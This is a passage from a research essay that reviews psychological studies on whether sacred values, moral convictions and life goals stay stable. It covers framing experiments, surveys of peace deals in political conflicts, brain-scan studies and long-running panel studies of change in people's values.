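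The students with few sacred values showed the usual framing effect. Averaged over the two versions, they took the certain outcome 78% of the time when the wording was positive and 31% when it was negative. Students with many sacred values took it 62% of the time with positive wording and about 56% with negative wording, a difference that was not significant. They mostly preferred to act under either wording, whereas earlier studies had found an omission bias, and they often explained their choices by citing a duty to help.

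The results call for caution, partly because each condition had only about five students with few sacred values and about eight with many. The study also used an unusual measure, counting a value as sacred if the student agreed that people should take the action "no matter how small the benefits". That is a duty to act, which is different from refusing to trade. Students answered this question after making their choices, so some may have claimed a duty to do what they had just chosen.

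*Influence of deontological versus consequentialist orientations on act choices and framing effects* (Tanner, Medin and Iliev, 2007) reports a larger follow-up, an online experiment with 248 people, mostly from Switzerland and Germany. The researchers measured sacred values with several questions, including whether people would compromise on them. They also asked how much duties and consequences had each mattered to a person's choice. The two concerns were unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03, so many people cared about both.

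This time, sacred values did not protect people from framing effects. People who held sacred values and also paid close attention to consequences showed large framing effects. People who paid little attention to consequences showed no reliable framing effect, whether or not they had sacred values. Tanner and colleagues guess that the students whose choices stayed steady in the first study also gave little weight to consequences, but this was not measured. The pattern held for the two environmental scenarios, but a third scenario, about sick elderly people, produced no typical framing effect.

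The follow-up suggests that some people avoid framing effects by not scoring the outcomes. This would make their choices invariant, but it fits awkwardly with V, which is supposed to score outcomes. It could still work if V scored acts as well, but a planner who ignored results would often choose badly between two ways of doing her duty.

Rewording can change people's answers to moral questions in general. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, most of them based on a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. In studies that gave each wording to different people, the average framing effect was 0.50 standard deviations. If people otherwise found the two options equally attractive, an effect of this size would mean that roughly 61% chose the certain option under one wording and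 39% under the other. But small studies with weak results often go unpublished, and correcting for this reduced the effect to 0.22, or roughly 55% against 45%.

In Tanner and Medin's experiment, the students with many sacred values shifted by about 6 percentage points. That is not far below the 10 points that the corrected average implies, and a study of 31 people could easily miss an effect of that size. The other students' shift of 47 points is more unusual. The two groups differed significantly, so sacred values may have made some difference, but the first study can't show that people who held them were immune to framing. McDonald and colleagues did not sort participants by their sacred values, and they say it remains unclear who is most susceptible to framing.

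### Rewording the question

Experimenters can also keep the outcomes the same and reword the question. Sachdeva and Medin, whose work Iliev and colleagues describe, asked some people whether it is less wrong for a harmful act to happen once than twice, and others whether it is worse for it to happen twice than once. The two questions mean the same thing, but people with sacred values said that the number mattered in 38% of cases when asked the "less" version and in 84% when asked the "worse" version. For people without sacred values, the figures were 48% and 74%. The rewording therefore affected people with sacred values more, and it changed one of the properties that Baron and Spranca had used to describe them.

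*Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?* (Bartels and Medin, 2007) reports a similar reversal among 74 students. Half answered the dam question in its usual form, deciding whether to open the dam if that meant losing 2 species and then giving the largest loss they would accept. The other half said yes or no to losses of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 species in turn. Students with more sacred values would accept smaller losses in the usual form (correlation −0.57) but larger losses with the list (correlation 0.38).

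Bartels and Medin attribute this to attention. The first form makes people think about whether it is acceptable to cause any extinction at all. The list repeats the act and varies only the numbers, so people compare the numbers. Someone who cares deeply about fish might then care more than others about saving as many species as possible. Bartels and Medin compare this to owning a family heirloom. The owner may be reluctant to sell it at any price, but if she decides to sell, the same respect for it may make her hold out for the best price.

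If this explanation is right, a single lasting concern could produce opposite answers, which would support the case for a stable core. But the result is shaky, and Baron and Ritov failed to replicate it in an online experiment. Baron also pointed out that the scoring treats a person who accepts every loss on the list as highly sensitive to the numbers, when she may favour acting without weighing them.

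Other experiments also support a role for attention. Iliev and Medin asked people to name the colours in which words were printed. People who cared strongly about abortion, whichever side they were on, were slower when the word was related to it, presumably because the meaning distracted them. Caring about the issue also reduced anchoring. When people guessed what percentage of American women had had an abortion, an irrelevant number in the question influenced most of them, but hardly affected those who thought abortion impermissible under any circumstances. This is a kind of resistance to context, but in guessing a fact rather than making a choice.

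Seeing two decisions together can also change a judgment. Bartels (2008) had people evaluate officials who either gave a vaccine that would kill 480 children or withheld it and let 600 die. When participants judged one decision at a time, those with sacred values were less likely than others to approve of giving the vaccine. When they saw both decisions on the same page, people with and without sacred values strongly preferred the one that saved more children. Showing the decisions together made them easier to compare, so some people may have noticed something they had missed. But the single description had already given the relevant numbers, and a V that scored both outcomes would have produced the same judgment in either format.

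Together, these experiments are evidence against the idea that sacred values generally pass the test of invariance. People's feeling that an act is forbidden may well be stable, but how much weight they give it relative to the number of lives or species at stake seems to depend heavily on which of the two the question brings to mind.

### Two sacred values in conflict

A person with one sacred value can rank any plan that respects it above any plan that doesn't, but if she has two, she may have to violate one to protect the other. If each had infinite worth, she would have no basis for choosing, like the donkey in the philosophical example that starves between two equally good piles of hay.

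Few people freeze in this way. Baron and Leshner asked 52 people to imagine being president of the United States and having to cut one of two government programmes, such as famine relief in Africa or the protection of endangered species. Participants gave one programme priority in 53% of cases when both were sacred to them, and in 57% when neither was. In 66% of the conflicts between sacred values, they thought that neither cut would be immoral. In only 7% did they say that both options would be wrong.

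People also tend to deny that such conflicts are real. In 23% of the cases with two sacred values, they claimed that such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12% of the other cases. For some sacred values, this is nearly true. A person can usually obey two prohibitions at once by doing nothing, whereas two duties to act can easily compete for the same money or time. Baron and Ritov (2009) argue in *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments* that absolute duties to act are rare because they could create endless obligations.

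A clear line between tragic and taboo trade-offs would help settle some conflicts, because people could weigh sacred values against each other without involving money, but the line can move. Tetlock found that 40% of people with sacred objections to a market in human organs changed their minds after he added that the market would operate only to save lives that would otherwise be lost, and that poor people would get help paying for transplants and would not have to sell their organs out of need. These details changed the proposal as well as its description, so dropping the objection may have been reasonable. It does suggest that these people were judging the market by a standard more basic than "no market in organs", perhaps whether it saved lives or treated the poor fairly.

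People can also resolve a conflict without having a V that settles it. Iliev and Medin tested this by asking people to choose among three charity programmes that would each save some mammal species from extinction and some children from starvation. One programme saved more children, another saved more species, and a third was slightly worse than one of the first two on both counts. Nobody has a good reason to pick the third, and its presence should not affect the choice between the other two. But it made people more likely to choose whichever programme was better than it on both counts.

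This effect was equally clear whether one, both or neither of the two causes was sacred. Iliev and Medin had expected it to disappear when only one was, because that cause should then have determined the choice. As with the doctor torn between honesty and kindness, calling a cause sacred did not fix how much weight it got, and a useless third option was enough to change the choice.

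## Sacred values in political conflicts and in brain scans

In political conflicts, unlike in most laboratory experiments, people have often spent years refusing to compromise, and some have lost homes or relatives as a result.

### Peace deals with money added

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed three groups in the West Bank and Gaza:

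- 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, many of whom would have to leave their homes to make room for a Palestinian state
- 535 Palestinian refugees
- 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad

The settlers, refugees and students all opposed compromise on the issues in dispute, but an issue counted as sacred only to those who ruled out compromise however much their people would gain. The Land of Israel was sacred to 46% of the settlers. The right of return, the refugees' claim to go back to their former homes inside Israel, was sacred to more than 80% of the refugees. Both the right of return and Jerusalem were sacred to 54% of the students.

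The researchers then showed each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In one experiment with the settlers, the versions were:

- **plain:** Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank to a new Palestinian state and takes in no refugees
- **with money:** the same, and the United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years
- **with a symbolic concession:** the plain deal, and the Palestinians also give up their claim to a right of return

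The concession had little practical value, since the plain deal already kept the refugees out of Israel.

Money and other benefits made the deals less objectionable to people who opposed compromise but did not hold the issue sacred. Among those who did hold it sacred, the same benefits increased both anger and support for violent opposition. Ginges and colleagues report this backfire effect as a shift in average ratings, which is statistically clear but hard to translate into numbers of people. They describe the effect of the symbolic concessions in odds:

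| People with a sacred value | Reaction to the deal | Odds, compared with the plain deal |
|---|---|---|
| Students | intense anger and disgust | × 0.52 |
| Settlers | intense support for violence | × 0.25 |
| Refugees | joy at hearing of a suicide attack | × 0.52 |

If 20% of a group would have reacted this way to the plain deal, multiplying the odds by 0.52 would leave about 11%, and by 0.25 about 6%. The concessions did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would work, so they probably appealed to people for some other reason.

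If a settler's V scored only land, safety and money, adding money to a deal would never lower its score. But payment may change what she thinks she is doing, from making a painful sacrifice for peace to selling something that is not hers to sell. If her V scores acts as well as outcomes, it could give the deal a lower score because she would be accepting payment. However, opposition among settlers with a sacred value also rose when another version of the deal offered them a life of peace and prosperity instead of cash.

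In *What Sustains Wars*, an overview of this research, Atran (2025) describes putting similar deals to political leaders. Mousa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected a deal without a right of return and became angry when the researchers added American aid. He was more receptive to an Israeli apology for Palestinian suffering in the 1948 war, which he called important "as a beginning". He and other Hamas leaders indicated that the right of return could stay non-negotiable in principle if Israel apologised, let in a token number of refugees and paid compensation. Money could apparently be acceptable as compensation for past harm, even though it was insulting as payment for giving up the right of return.

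Atran grants that the leaders may have been posturing. If they were sincere, their principle ruled out selling the right of return but still left open how many refugees would actually go home.

### How nuclear energy became sacred to some Iranians

Claims to Jerusalem are very old, but people can also come to hold newer things sacred. In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,997 Iranians online, just over half of them living in Iran. They asked 1,418 about nuclear energy and the other 579 about nuclear weapons. Of those asked about energy, 14% said giving up the programme was unacceptable however great the benefits, and 13% of those asked about weapons gave the same answer.

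In the plain deal, Iran and Israel would both surrender their nuclear facilities to the United Nations. Two other versions added either $40 billion for Iran or a threat of new sanctions if Iran refused. Dehghani and colleagues combined the results for these two versions because people reacted to them similarly. Among those who held nuclear energy sacred, adding money or a threat lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. These effects were about 0.3 and 0.4 of a standard deviation, based on a rough calculation from the test statistics. The drop in approval is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction.

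Dehghani and colleagues found no backfire effect for nuclear weapons and concluded that the effect was specific to energy. The evidence for that contrast is thin, because only 75 people held weapons sacred and a direct comparison of the two experiments found no significant difference in the size of the effect, although the difference in anger came close to significance.

Iranians who held a nuclear programme sacred tended to be more religious and closer to the regime. In the more rural provinces, 18% held this view, compared with 13% in urban areas such as Tehran. The government had long defended nuclear energy in sacred terms, while many religious leaders had declared the use of nuclear weapons forbidden. Official rhetoric may therefore have helped make nuclear energy sacred. But Dehghani and colleagues questioned each person only once, so they didn't observe the change. Religious supporters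 of the regime may simply have been more willing to adopt its position.

A new sacred value may be a new way of serving an old terminal goal. Participants linked nuclear energy to national respect and religious duty more than they did nuclear weapons. Someone who has cared about Iran's independence all her life may have come to believe that it now requires reactors. She would then have kept her older value, while politics changed what she thought it required.

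### Refusing to sell a statement

Although researchers can't pay anyone to give up Jerusalem, they can pay people to sign a piece of paper. In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) showed 43 adults 62 pairs of opposing statements. Some were trivial, such as "You are a Pepsi drinker", and others concerned belief in God or killing an innocent person. The researchers scanned 32 of the participants with fMRI, which tracks blood flow as an indirect sign of brain activity.

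Participants first read the statements one at a time, then chose the one in each pair that was true of them. After the scan, they learned that they could name a price from $1 to $100 for each answer or refuse to sell it. They then rolled dice to get a number up to 100. If the number was higher than their price, they sold the answer for that many dollars and had to sign a document stating the opposite. Berns and colleagues treated an answer as sacred if the participant refused to sell it. On average, people put 59% of their answers up for sale, with a range from 8% to 100%.

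The stakes were smaller than they look, because each participant received the average of the results for all the items, not the total. Someone who offered an answer for $1 could expect to sell it for about $50, but that would add only about 80 cents to her final payment. If she refused that amount to disown God, for example, her refusal is weak evidence that she would refuse any sum. Berns and colleagues argue that a higher limit would have changed little, because fewer and fewer people named prices as the amounts approached $100. The refusals are also striking because signing committed people to nothing.

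The researchers looked at brain activity from the first stage, when participants were only reading and did not yet know about the sale. When participants read statements they later refused to sell, activity was higher in the left temporoparietal junction, which earlier studies had linked to moral judgement, and in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which they had linked to recalling rules. Parts of the parietal cortex associated with weighing costs and benefits were more active for statements that participants later put up for sale. Berns and colleagues infer that people retrieve sacred values as rules about right and wrong, without calculating costs and benefits.

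### Inferring a rule from brain activity

That inference goes from an active region to the mental process behind it. It would be strong only if the region were rarely active during other processes. Suppose a region is active in 80% of tasks that involve recalling a rule and in 40% of those that don't. Someone who thought a task had a 50% chance of involving a rule should raise that to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 67% after seeing the activity. Both of the regions that Berns and colleagues emphasise have other roles. The temporoparietal junction is active when people think about what others believe, and researchers have long associated the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex with language.

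Berns and colleagues also tried to identify the relevant brain regions in their own participants by comparing choices that people explained by right and wrong with choices they explained by costs and benefits. But people gave "right and wrong" as their reason for 73% of the answers they had refused to sell and for only 28% of the others. Like the comparison between those two groups of answers, this one therefore largely compared topics such as God and killing with topics such as Pepsi and dogs, and any other difference between the topics could have affected both. The researchers checked several alternative explanations, including the length of the statements and whether the law covered them, and their main results held.

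Even if a scan could prove that someone had recalled a rule, it would not show why she has the rule. A driver may turn down a glass of wine because she remembers that she never drinks before driving, although she adopted that rule out of fear of killing someone. To find out whether she values the rule for more than preventing deaths, researchers would have to see what she does when breaking it would save lives, as in the dilemma about the dam and the fish.

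### Exclusion and the opinions of peers

*Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* (Pretus, Hamid and colleagues, 2018) tested whether rejection could make ordinary values more like sacred ones. The researchers surveyed 535 men of Moroccan origin around Barcelona and recruited 38 who said they were willing to support or take part in violence for jihadist causes. They identified six sacred values and six ordinary ones for each man, on issues such as strict Islamic law and caricatures of the Prophet Muhammad. On a scale from 1 to 7, the men's willingness to fight and die averaged 4.69 for sacred values and 3.33 for ordinary ones.

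Each man then played a two-minute online ball game with three supposed players who had Spanish names. Half the men got the ball a third of the time, and the other half got it only twice in 30 throws. The excluded men became more willing to fight for their ordinary values, but their ratings of sacred values did not change in the same way. During the ratings, the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region that Pretus and colleagues associate with recalling rules, was more active for sacred values than for ordinary ones. This gap was smaller among the excluded men because the region was more active when they considered their ordinary values.

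However, the ordinary values did not clearly become sacred. When the researchers repeated the trade-off questions, the excluded men refused to trade an average of 1.54 of their six ordinary values, compared with 1.25 for the others. The difference could easily be due to chance. Even the men who had not been left out of the game changed their answers on about a fifth of their ordinary values within roughly two hours. Many values near the borderline may count as sacred on one occasion and not on the next.

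Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, studied peer pressure in 30 men from Barcelona's Pakistani community. All supported Lashkar-et-Taiba, the militant group that carried out the 2008 Mumbai attacks. Their willingness to fight and die averaged 6.61 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for ordinary ones. The researchers then showed them invented ratings attributed to the local Pakistani community. When these were two points lower than a man's own, he tended to lower his rating afterwards. The researchers detected no difference in this effect between sacred and ordinary values, although the lower ratings made the men angrier when the value was sacred.

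Hamid and colleagues measured the effect on what the men said they would do for a value, not on whether they would trade it away. Sheikh, Ginges and Atran, in *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, found that Palestinians who held the disputed issues sacred were less open to social influence than other Palestinians. Both results can be true if people hold on to a value while the sacrifices they will make for it vary. Former extremists seem to fit this pattern, since they more often stop fighting for their beliefs than give them up. Threats can have the opposite effect to moderate peers and make people more willing to sacrifice. Atran reports that in a large Spanish sample, the 12% who held democracy sacred and felt deeply bound to their country showed greater willingness to make sacrifices only after researchers reminded them of terrorism.

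This variation is a problem for anyone who wants sacred values to serve as V. Refusing to sell a sacred value rules out some plans, but a planner must still decide whether to defend that value by voting, giving up a job or risking her life. If a stranger's rating or a reminder of terrorism affects that decision, the sacred value alone does not determine it.

The brain results of the two Barcelona studies also conflict. Hamid and colleagues found less activity in the inferior frontal gyrus for sacred values, while Pretus and colleagues found more, yet both teams took their results as signs that people don't weigh costs and benefits. Hamid and colleagues suggest that their results differ from earlier ones because their participants were rating their willingness to fight and not just reading, but the men in Pretus and colleagues' study were doing the same. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal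 cortex also rose with the men's willingness to fight for sacred values, and Berns and colleagues had said this region should respond if people calculate the utility of such values. As *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* notes, both Barcelona teams chose people for their extreme views, which limits what their scans can show about anyone else.

### Measuring the same people again

Most of these studies measured people's sacred values only once, so they can't show how long a refusal lasts. Two of the scanning studies included a follow-up. Berns and colleagues asked 28 people to choose between the same statements again after 6 to 14 months. People made the same choice 96.4% of the time for answers they had refused to sell, and these answers were more stable than the ones they had put up for sale. The researchers did not repeat the auction, so they can't say whether people would still have refused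 the money.

Hamid and colleagues repeated their trade-off questions with 18 of their 30 participants after six months. The correlation between the two classifications was 0.90, meaning roughly 95% of the values stayed in the same category. The researchers had chosen each man's six most important sacred values, so this is good evidence that the firmest refusals last for months. The values that changed rapidly in the other Barcelona study were not sacred to begin with, so the two results do not conflict.

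Longer or larger studies have mostly measured moral conviction, which is broader than refusing to trade. Luttrell and Togans (2020), in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, ran five studies that followed people's attitudes on 19 topics and found that attitudes with a perceived moral basis were more stable. But Carnegie Mellon University research on COVID-19 vaccines found that Twitter users who framed the issue in moral terms were generally more likely to change their position. The exceptions were people who wrote about protecting others or loyalty to their group. Moral language in a tweet may be a poor guide to private conviction, which could explain part of the difference between these findings.

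Atran also describes a study in 35 Spanish prisons that compared how attached prisoners were to their group and their main value at sentencing with how attached they were an average of nearly five years later. Convicted jihadists reported that both attachments had lasted, while members of violent gangs reported that both had weakened, although the prisons had separated both kinds of prisoner from their comrades. But these were the prisoners' own impressions of how they had changed, and those who take pride in their constancy may remember having always felt as they do now.

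## Studies of identity and long-term life goals

People may take pride in their constancy because they regard some of their attachments as part of who they are. An identity commitment of this kind differs from a value rating because it names a kind of person or a project, and it organises years of action. A woman who rates benevolence at 6 out of 7 could spend next year in almost any way. If she has become a midwife, or has promised to raise her late brother's children, she has already settled how she will spend most of her days, and many smaller plans follow from that. (Plans that settle later plans are central to the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intentions.)

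Commitments should therefore do better than values on the test of control and, within their own area, the test of determinacy. It is less clear that they persist, since a career or a cause can end in a way that a general concern for security cannot.

### Life goals from college to midlife

Psychologists come close to measuring identity commitments when they ask about major life goals, such as having a successful career or helping people in need. *Stability and Change in Personality Traits and Major Life Goals From College to Midlife* (Atherton, Grijalva and colleagues, 2020) places these goals between general values and everyday aims like getting a good mark in an exam. The sample was 508 students who entered the University of California at Berkeley in 1992, at an average age of 18.6. They rated the importance of up to 25 goals on a scale from 1 to 5, six times during college. About 20 years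 after graduation, 251 of them rated the goals again, at an average age of 40.8.

The table shows how well people's ratings at one age predicted their ratings at another. Atherton and colleagues corrected these correlations for measurement error.

| Type of goal | Age 18 to 22 | Age 22 to 40 | Age 18 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Family and relationships | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
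| Aesthetic (being creative) | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Political (influence in public affairs) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Social (helping others in need) | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Hedonistic (fun and pleasure) | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Economic (career and wealth) | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Life goals change more slowly after college. The average correlation between earlier and later goals was 0.63 over the four years of college and 0.55 over the next 18 years. If the graduates' goals had kept changing at the college rate, the second correlation would have been about 0.63^4.5 ≈ 0.13.

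Part of what people wanted at 18 also seems to have lasted through the changes. If goals at 18 were linked to goals at 40 only through goals at 22, the average correlation between 18 and 40 should be about 0.63 × 0.55 ≈ 0.35. It was 0.49, and the correlation was also higher than predicted for each of the seven types of goal. Some students apparently moved away from their earlier goals during college and later moved back. Answering habits could explain some of this, because a person who rates every goal as important at 18 may still do so at 40.

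A correlation of 0.49 allows for a lot of change. For economic goals, if we pick two people at random, the one who cared more about money and career at 18 will also care more at 40 only about 62% of the time. For religious goals, the figure is about 72%. The correction for error raises all these correlations, so life goals do not look more stable than the basic values in the panels described earlier.

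On average, every type of goal became less important with age. The fall was smallest for helping others (0.08 standard deviations) and largest for political goals (0.40). Atherton and colleagues had expected a decline, either because people have limited time and drop conflicting goals or because they have already achieved some of their goals. A woman who hoped at 18 to marry someday and married at 30 may rate marriage as a less important goal at 40 without caring any less about her husband. Achievement is a less likely explanation for the fall in political goals, since presumably few of the graduates had gained much influence in public affairs.

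About half of the original students did not take part in the final survey, and those students had rated political and family goals slightly higher at 18 than the students who did. Researchers also can't tell from the ratings whether anyone spent the intervening years working towards a goal, because the ratings don't cover what people did.

### Freedom Summer, two decades later

In the summer of 1964, civil rights groups brought hundreds of volunteers, many of them white students from the North, to Mississippi for the dangerous work of registering Black voters. The sociologist Doug McAdam later obtained the application forms, including those of accepted applicants who withdrew before the project began. About two decades after that summer, he sent questionnaires to both groups, and 212 volunteers and 118 people who had withdrawn replied.

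According to a 2008 summary of McAdam's *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (1989), both groups had been politically active before the project, and their applications were similar in many ways. Afterwards, the volunteers were far more active than those who had withdrawn, and they remained more active in the long run. They also started full-time work later, earned less and divorced more often. They earned less partly because they looked for jobs in activism.

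This is better evidence of control than most of the studies of values provide, because the volunteers gave something up. They also kept going after the political mood turned against them. McAdam's 1988 book, quoted in Milan's *Personal costs of activism*, describes them as "idealists in a cynical age" who were drifting further from mainstream society each day.

However, the applicants chose whether to go, so the comparison is not an experiment. In earlier work on the same applications, McAdam found that those who went had belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work and had closer ties to other volunteers. These differences could explain some of their later activism even if the summer had no effect on them. The people who answered may also differ from those who didn't. McAdam had applications from 720 people who went and 241 who withdrew, but his 1989 results cover about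 29% of the first group and 49% of the second. If volunteers who had left politics were harder to trace or less willing to reply, the results would exaggerate how long the commitment lasted.

More recent research gives selection a larger role. *Predicting the Onset, Evolution, and Postgraduate Impact of College Activism* (2022), on which McAdam also worked, reports on a class of students surveyed over six years, before, during and after college. Contrary to most earlier studies, students' predisposition to activism strongly predicted how active they became in college. Activism at the end of college predicted activism two years after graduation. Some of the Freedom Summer volunteers may therefore have already been disposed to lifelong activism when they applied.

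Whichever explanation is right, other people seem to have helped keep the commitment going. The volunteers who stayed in touch with one another were the most active, and those who had gone to Mississippi were more likely to belong to political organisations years later. These ties may result from activism as well as cause it, since people who leave a movement tend to lose touch with its members. McFarland and Thomas (2006) used two national panels to try to separate cause from effect in a study of young people's clubs and associations. Young people who had joined groups that involved community service, public speaking or representing others were more politically active later in life, even after the researchers accounted for differences in who joins.

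Demanding service does not always have this effect. Hamilton College's *Doug McAdam Speaks on the Civic Effects of Teach for America* reports that McAdam later studied Teach For America, which places graduates in schools in poor areas, and lectured on the "curious contrast" between its long-term civic impact and that of Freedom Summer.

If friends and employers sustain a commitment, its persistence is weaker evidence of a fixed V inside the person. Suppose a former volunteer works for a tenants' union, is married to an organiser and spends her weekends with old comrades. If she left politics, she would lose her job and most of her social life, so she might stay even if she cared about the cause much less than she used to. But she may have chosen the job, the marriage and the friends because she cared. A researcher who wanted to find out how much the commitment depends on her surroundings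 would have to follow people who lost similar jobs or social ties through no choice of their own, for instance when an organisation closed.

### Moral traits and the true self

In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) reported five experiments on which changes people think would turn someone into a different person. In a typical question, a man changes in one way after an accident, such as losing his memory, and participants judge how much he is still the same person. Changes in moral traits such as honesty or empathy affected these judgments most. Memories came next, especially emotional and autobiographical ones. Basic perception mattered about as little as physical traits.

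The same pattern appears when families describe real illnesses. In 2015 Strohminger and Nichols published a study of people whose relatives had neurodegenerative diseases. According to a contributor to Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, families of patients with frontotemporal dementia, which affects moral judgement, felt the loss of the person's true self more acutely than families of patients with Alzheimer's disease did.

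These studies show what people believe about identity, not whether moral traits are stable. If a man's honesty matters more to his identity than his memory does, it doesn't follow that his honesty is likely to last longer. The dementia study even suggests the opposite, because it concerns people whose moral behaviour had changed enough for their families to notice. Strohminger and Nichols propose that ideas of identity depend on the traits that affect social relationships. For example, it is much harder for a daughter to go on loving a father who has become cruel than one who forgets her birthday.

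The answers also depend on who is judging. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people who score higher on a measure of psychopathy give moral traits less extra weight, or none, when they judge identity. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people think of others' true selves as morally good, a result that Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) discuss alongside the work on moral traits. People attribute the traits they approve of to the true self. If a man gives up hunting, his vegetarian sister may think he has finally become himself, while his old hunting partner may think he is no longer being himself.

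The belief that people have a true self that is good is widespread. Cognition and Culture reports it even among Tibetan Buddhists, whose doctrine holds that there is no self. People also tend to think the true self cannot change.

Together, these two beliefs can produce a sense of continuity however much a person changes. Suppose a woman was ruthless in her twenties and is kind at fifty. She approves of kindness, so she counts it as part of her true self, and since she thinks a true self can't change, she concludes that she was always kind underneath. If she had come to admire ruthlessness instead, she could have concluded just as sincerely that she was always ruthless underneath. A researcher can learn what she values now from her account of a lasting core, but very little about what she valued thirty years ago.

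### The end of history illusion

If people underestimate how much their values change, they will think their core is more stable than it is. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, looked for this bias in more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In the study of values, 2,717 adults rated the importance of ten of Schwartz's values. Some then rated the values as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared the changes that people of one age predicted with the changes that people ten years older remembered. For example, they compared 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories of the same decade of life.

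At every age, people expected their values to change less than the older group remembered theirs changing. The gap narrowed with age but persisted among people over 50. It also appeared for personality and for preferences such as a favourite band, and was about three times as large for values as for personality.

The study did not follow anyone over time, so the older group might have remembered more change than had occurred. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this for personality, using a separate panel of 3,808 Americans known as MIDUS. On an index where 1 means no change, the panel members' actual scores over about ten years came to 0.52. In the original study, participants' memories implied 0.51 and their predictions 0.65, so the predictions seemed to be wrong. But the panel used a different personality questionnaire, and Jarrett (2013) points out in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*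 that the researchers made no such check for values.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a subtler problem, which *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains with an example. Someone scores 50 out of 100 on extraversion and expects to move by 15 points over the next decade, but has no idea in which direction. The best single prediction is halfway between 35 and 65, which is 50. A researcher who subtracts the present score from this prediction will conclude that the person expects no change, when in fact she expects a change of 15 points. In general, if D is the change in a score and E stands for the average over what might happen,

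|E(D)| ≤ E(|D|).

The study compared predictions like those on the left with memories like those on the right, so even people with perfect foresight would have appeared to have the illusion. The questions about preferences have a similar problem. If everyone has a 40% chance of changing their best friend within ten years, each person should predict that the friend will stay the same, but 40% of them will be wrong.

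Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They asked another 1,163 adults how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would change, which doesn't require guessing a direction. People still expected less change than others remembered. This makes the illusion harder to dismiss entirely, but the question was vague and did not mention values. Readers of Ellenberg's blog reanalysed the data sets that allowed a fairer comparison and found that most of the effect disappeared.

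*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed the same people over time, 155 students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. It measured the same ten values, along with personality and, in the second group, quiz performance. Participants expected less change than they later remembered, which replicates the original result, but the difference was small, at 0.18 standard deviations. Their predictions and memories both greatly underestimated the actual changes in their answers, by 0.72 and 0.51 standard deviations respectively.

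The larger figures may be partly due to noise, so some of the change that the students failed to predict may not have happened. The students gave their predictions and present ratings in a single sitting, but actual change is the difference between answers given months apart, each with its own random error. In a separate sample, one of the personality measures had a retest correlation of about 0.8 after only two weeks. If random error is the only reason that correlation is below 1, two ratings by a person who has not changed will differ by about half a standard deviation on average.

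Ellenberg's objection and noise are less of a problem for another of Molouki and colleagues' findings, that the students on average predicted more improvement than occurred. Random errors should roughly cancel out in such an average. On most measures, about half of the students improved and half declined, but few had expected to decline. People may therefore be more inclined to expect only improvement than to think they have stopped changing, which fits the belief in a good true self.

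There was a similar dispute about life satisfaction. In *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, Harris and Busseri (2019) compared 2,390 people's predictions with what happened, using three waves of MIDUS about nine years apart. They found that 38% were accurate, 26% expected too much change and 36% too little, and concluded that the illusion did not describe most people. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) replied in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* that people on average underestimated how far their own ratings would move. Busseri and Harris (2020) confirmed this in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, with an average predicted change of 0.82 points on an 11-point scale and an average actual change of 0.97. They also showed that people under 60 expected too much improvement. The two sides therefore largely agree on the numbers.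 The gap of 0.15 points is small, and random error could account for some of it.

### How much a sense of continuity proves

The MIDUS data also show that people's present life satisfaction was a better guide to their past and future satisfaction than their own memories and predictions were. Harris and Busseri report that present satisfaction correlated at 0.52 with satisfaction nine years later, while people's predictions correlated with it at only 0.36. Present satisfaction correlated at 0.46 with the ratings people had given about ten years before, while their memories of how satisfied they had been correlated with those ratings at 0.39. Satisfaction depends more on circumstances than values do, so people may judge changes in their values more accurately, but nobody seems to have shown that they do.

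People also misjudge which of their characteristics last. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change over a lifetime, and the respondents rated the main personality traits among the most stable. But in panels covering 166,971 people, average levels of these traits changed about as much as self-esteem or life satisfaction, and sometimes more. Wright and colleagues suggest that people may not count successful self-improvement as change because they see it as uncovering who they always were. The importance of religion did hold fairly steady, moving up and down less over the lifespan than any of the other 31 characteristics the researchers tracked. Religious goals were also the most stable in the Berkeley panel.

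A feeling of continuity is evidence of real continuity only if people who have changed are less likely to have it than people who haven't. Research on the true self suggests they may not be, at least when they approve of the change. Someone who says she has always cared about justice may well be right, since many values and goals last for decades, but her saying so makes it only slightly more likely. A record of what she has done is better evidence. The Freedom Summer volunteers could point to memberships, jobs and lower earnings, which are harder to reinvent than memories of past feelings.

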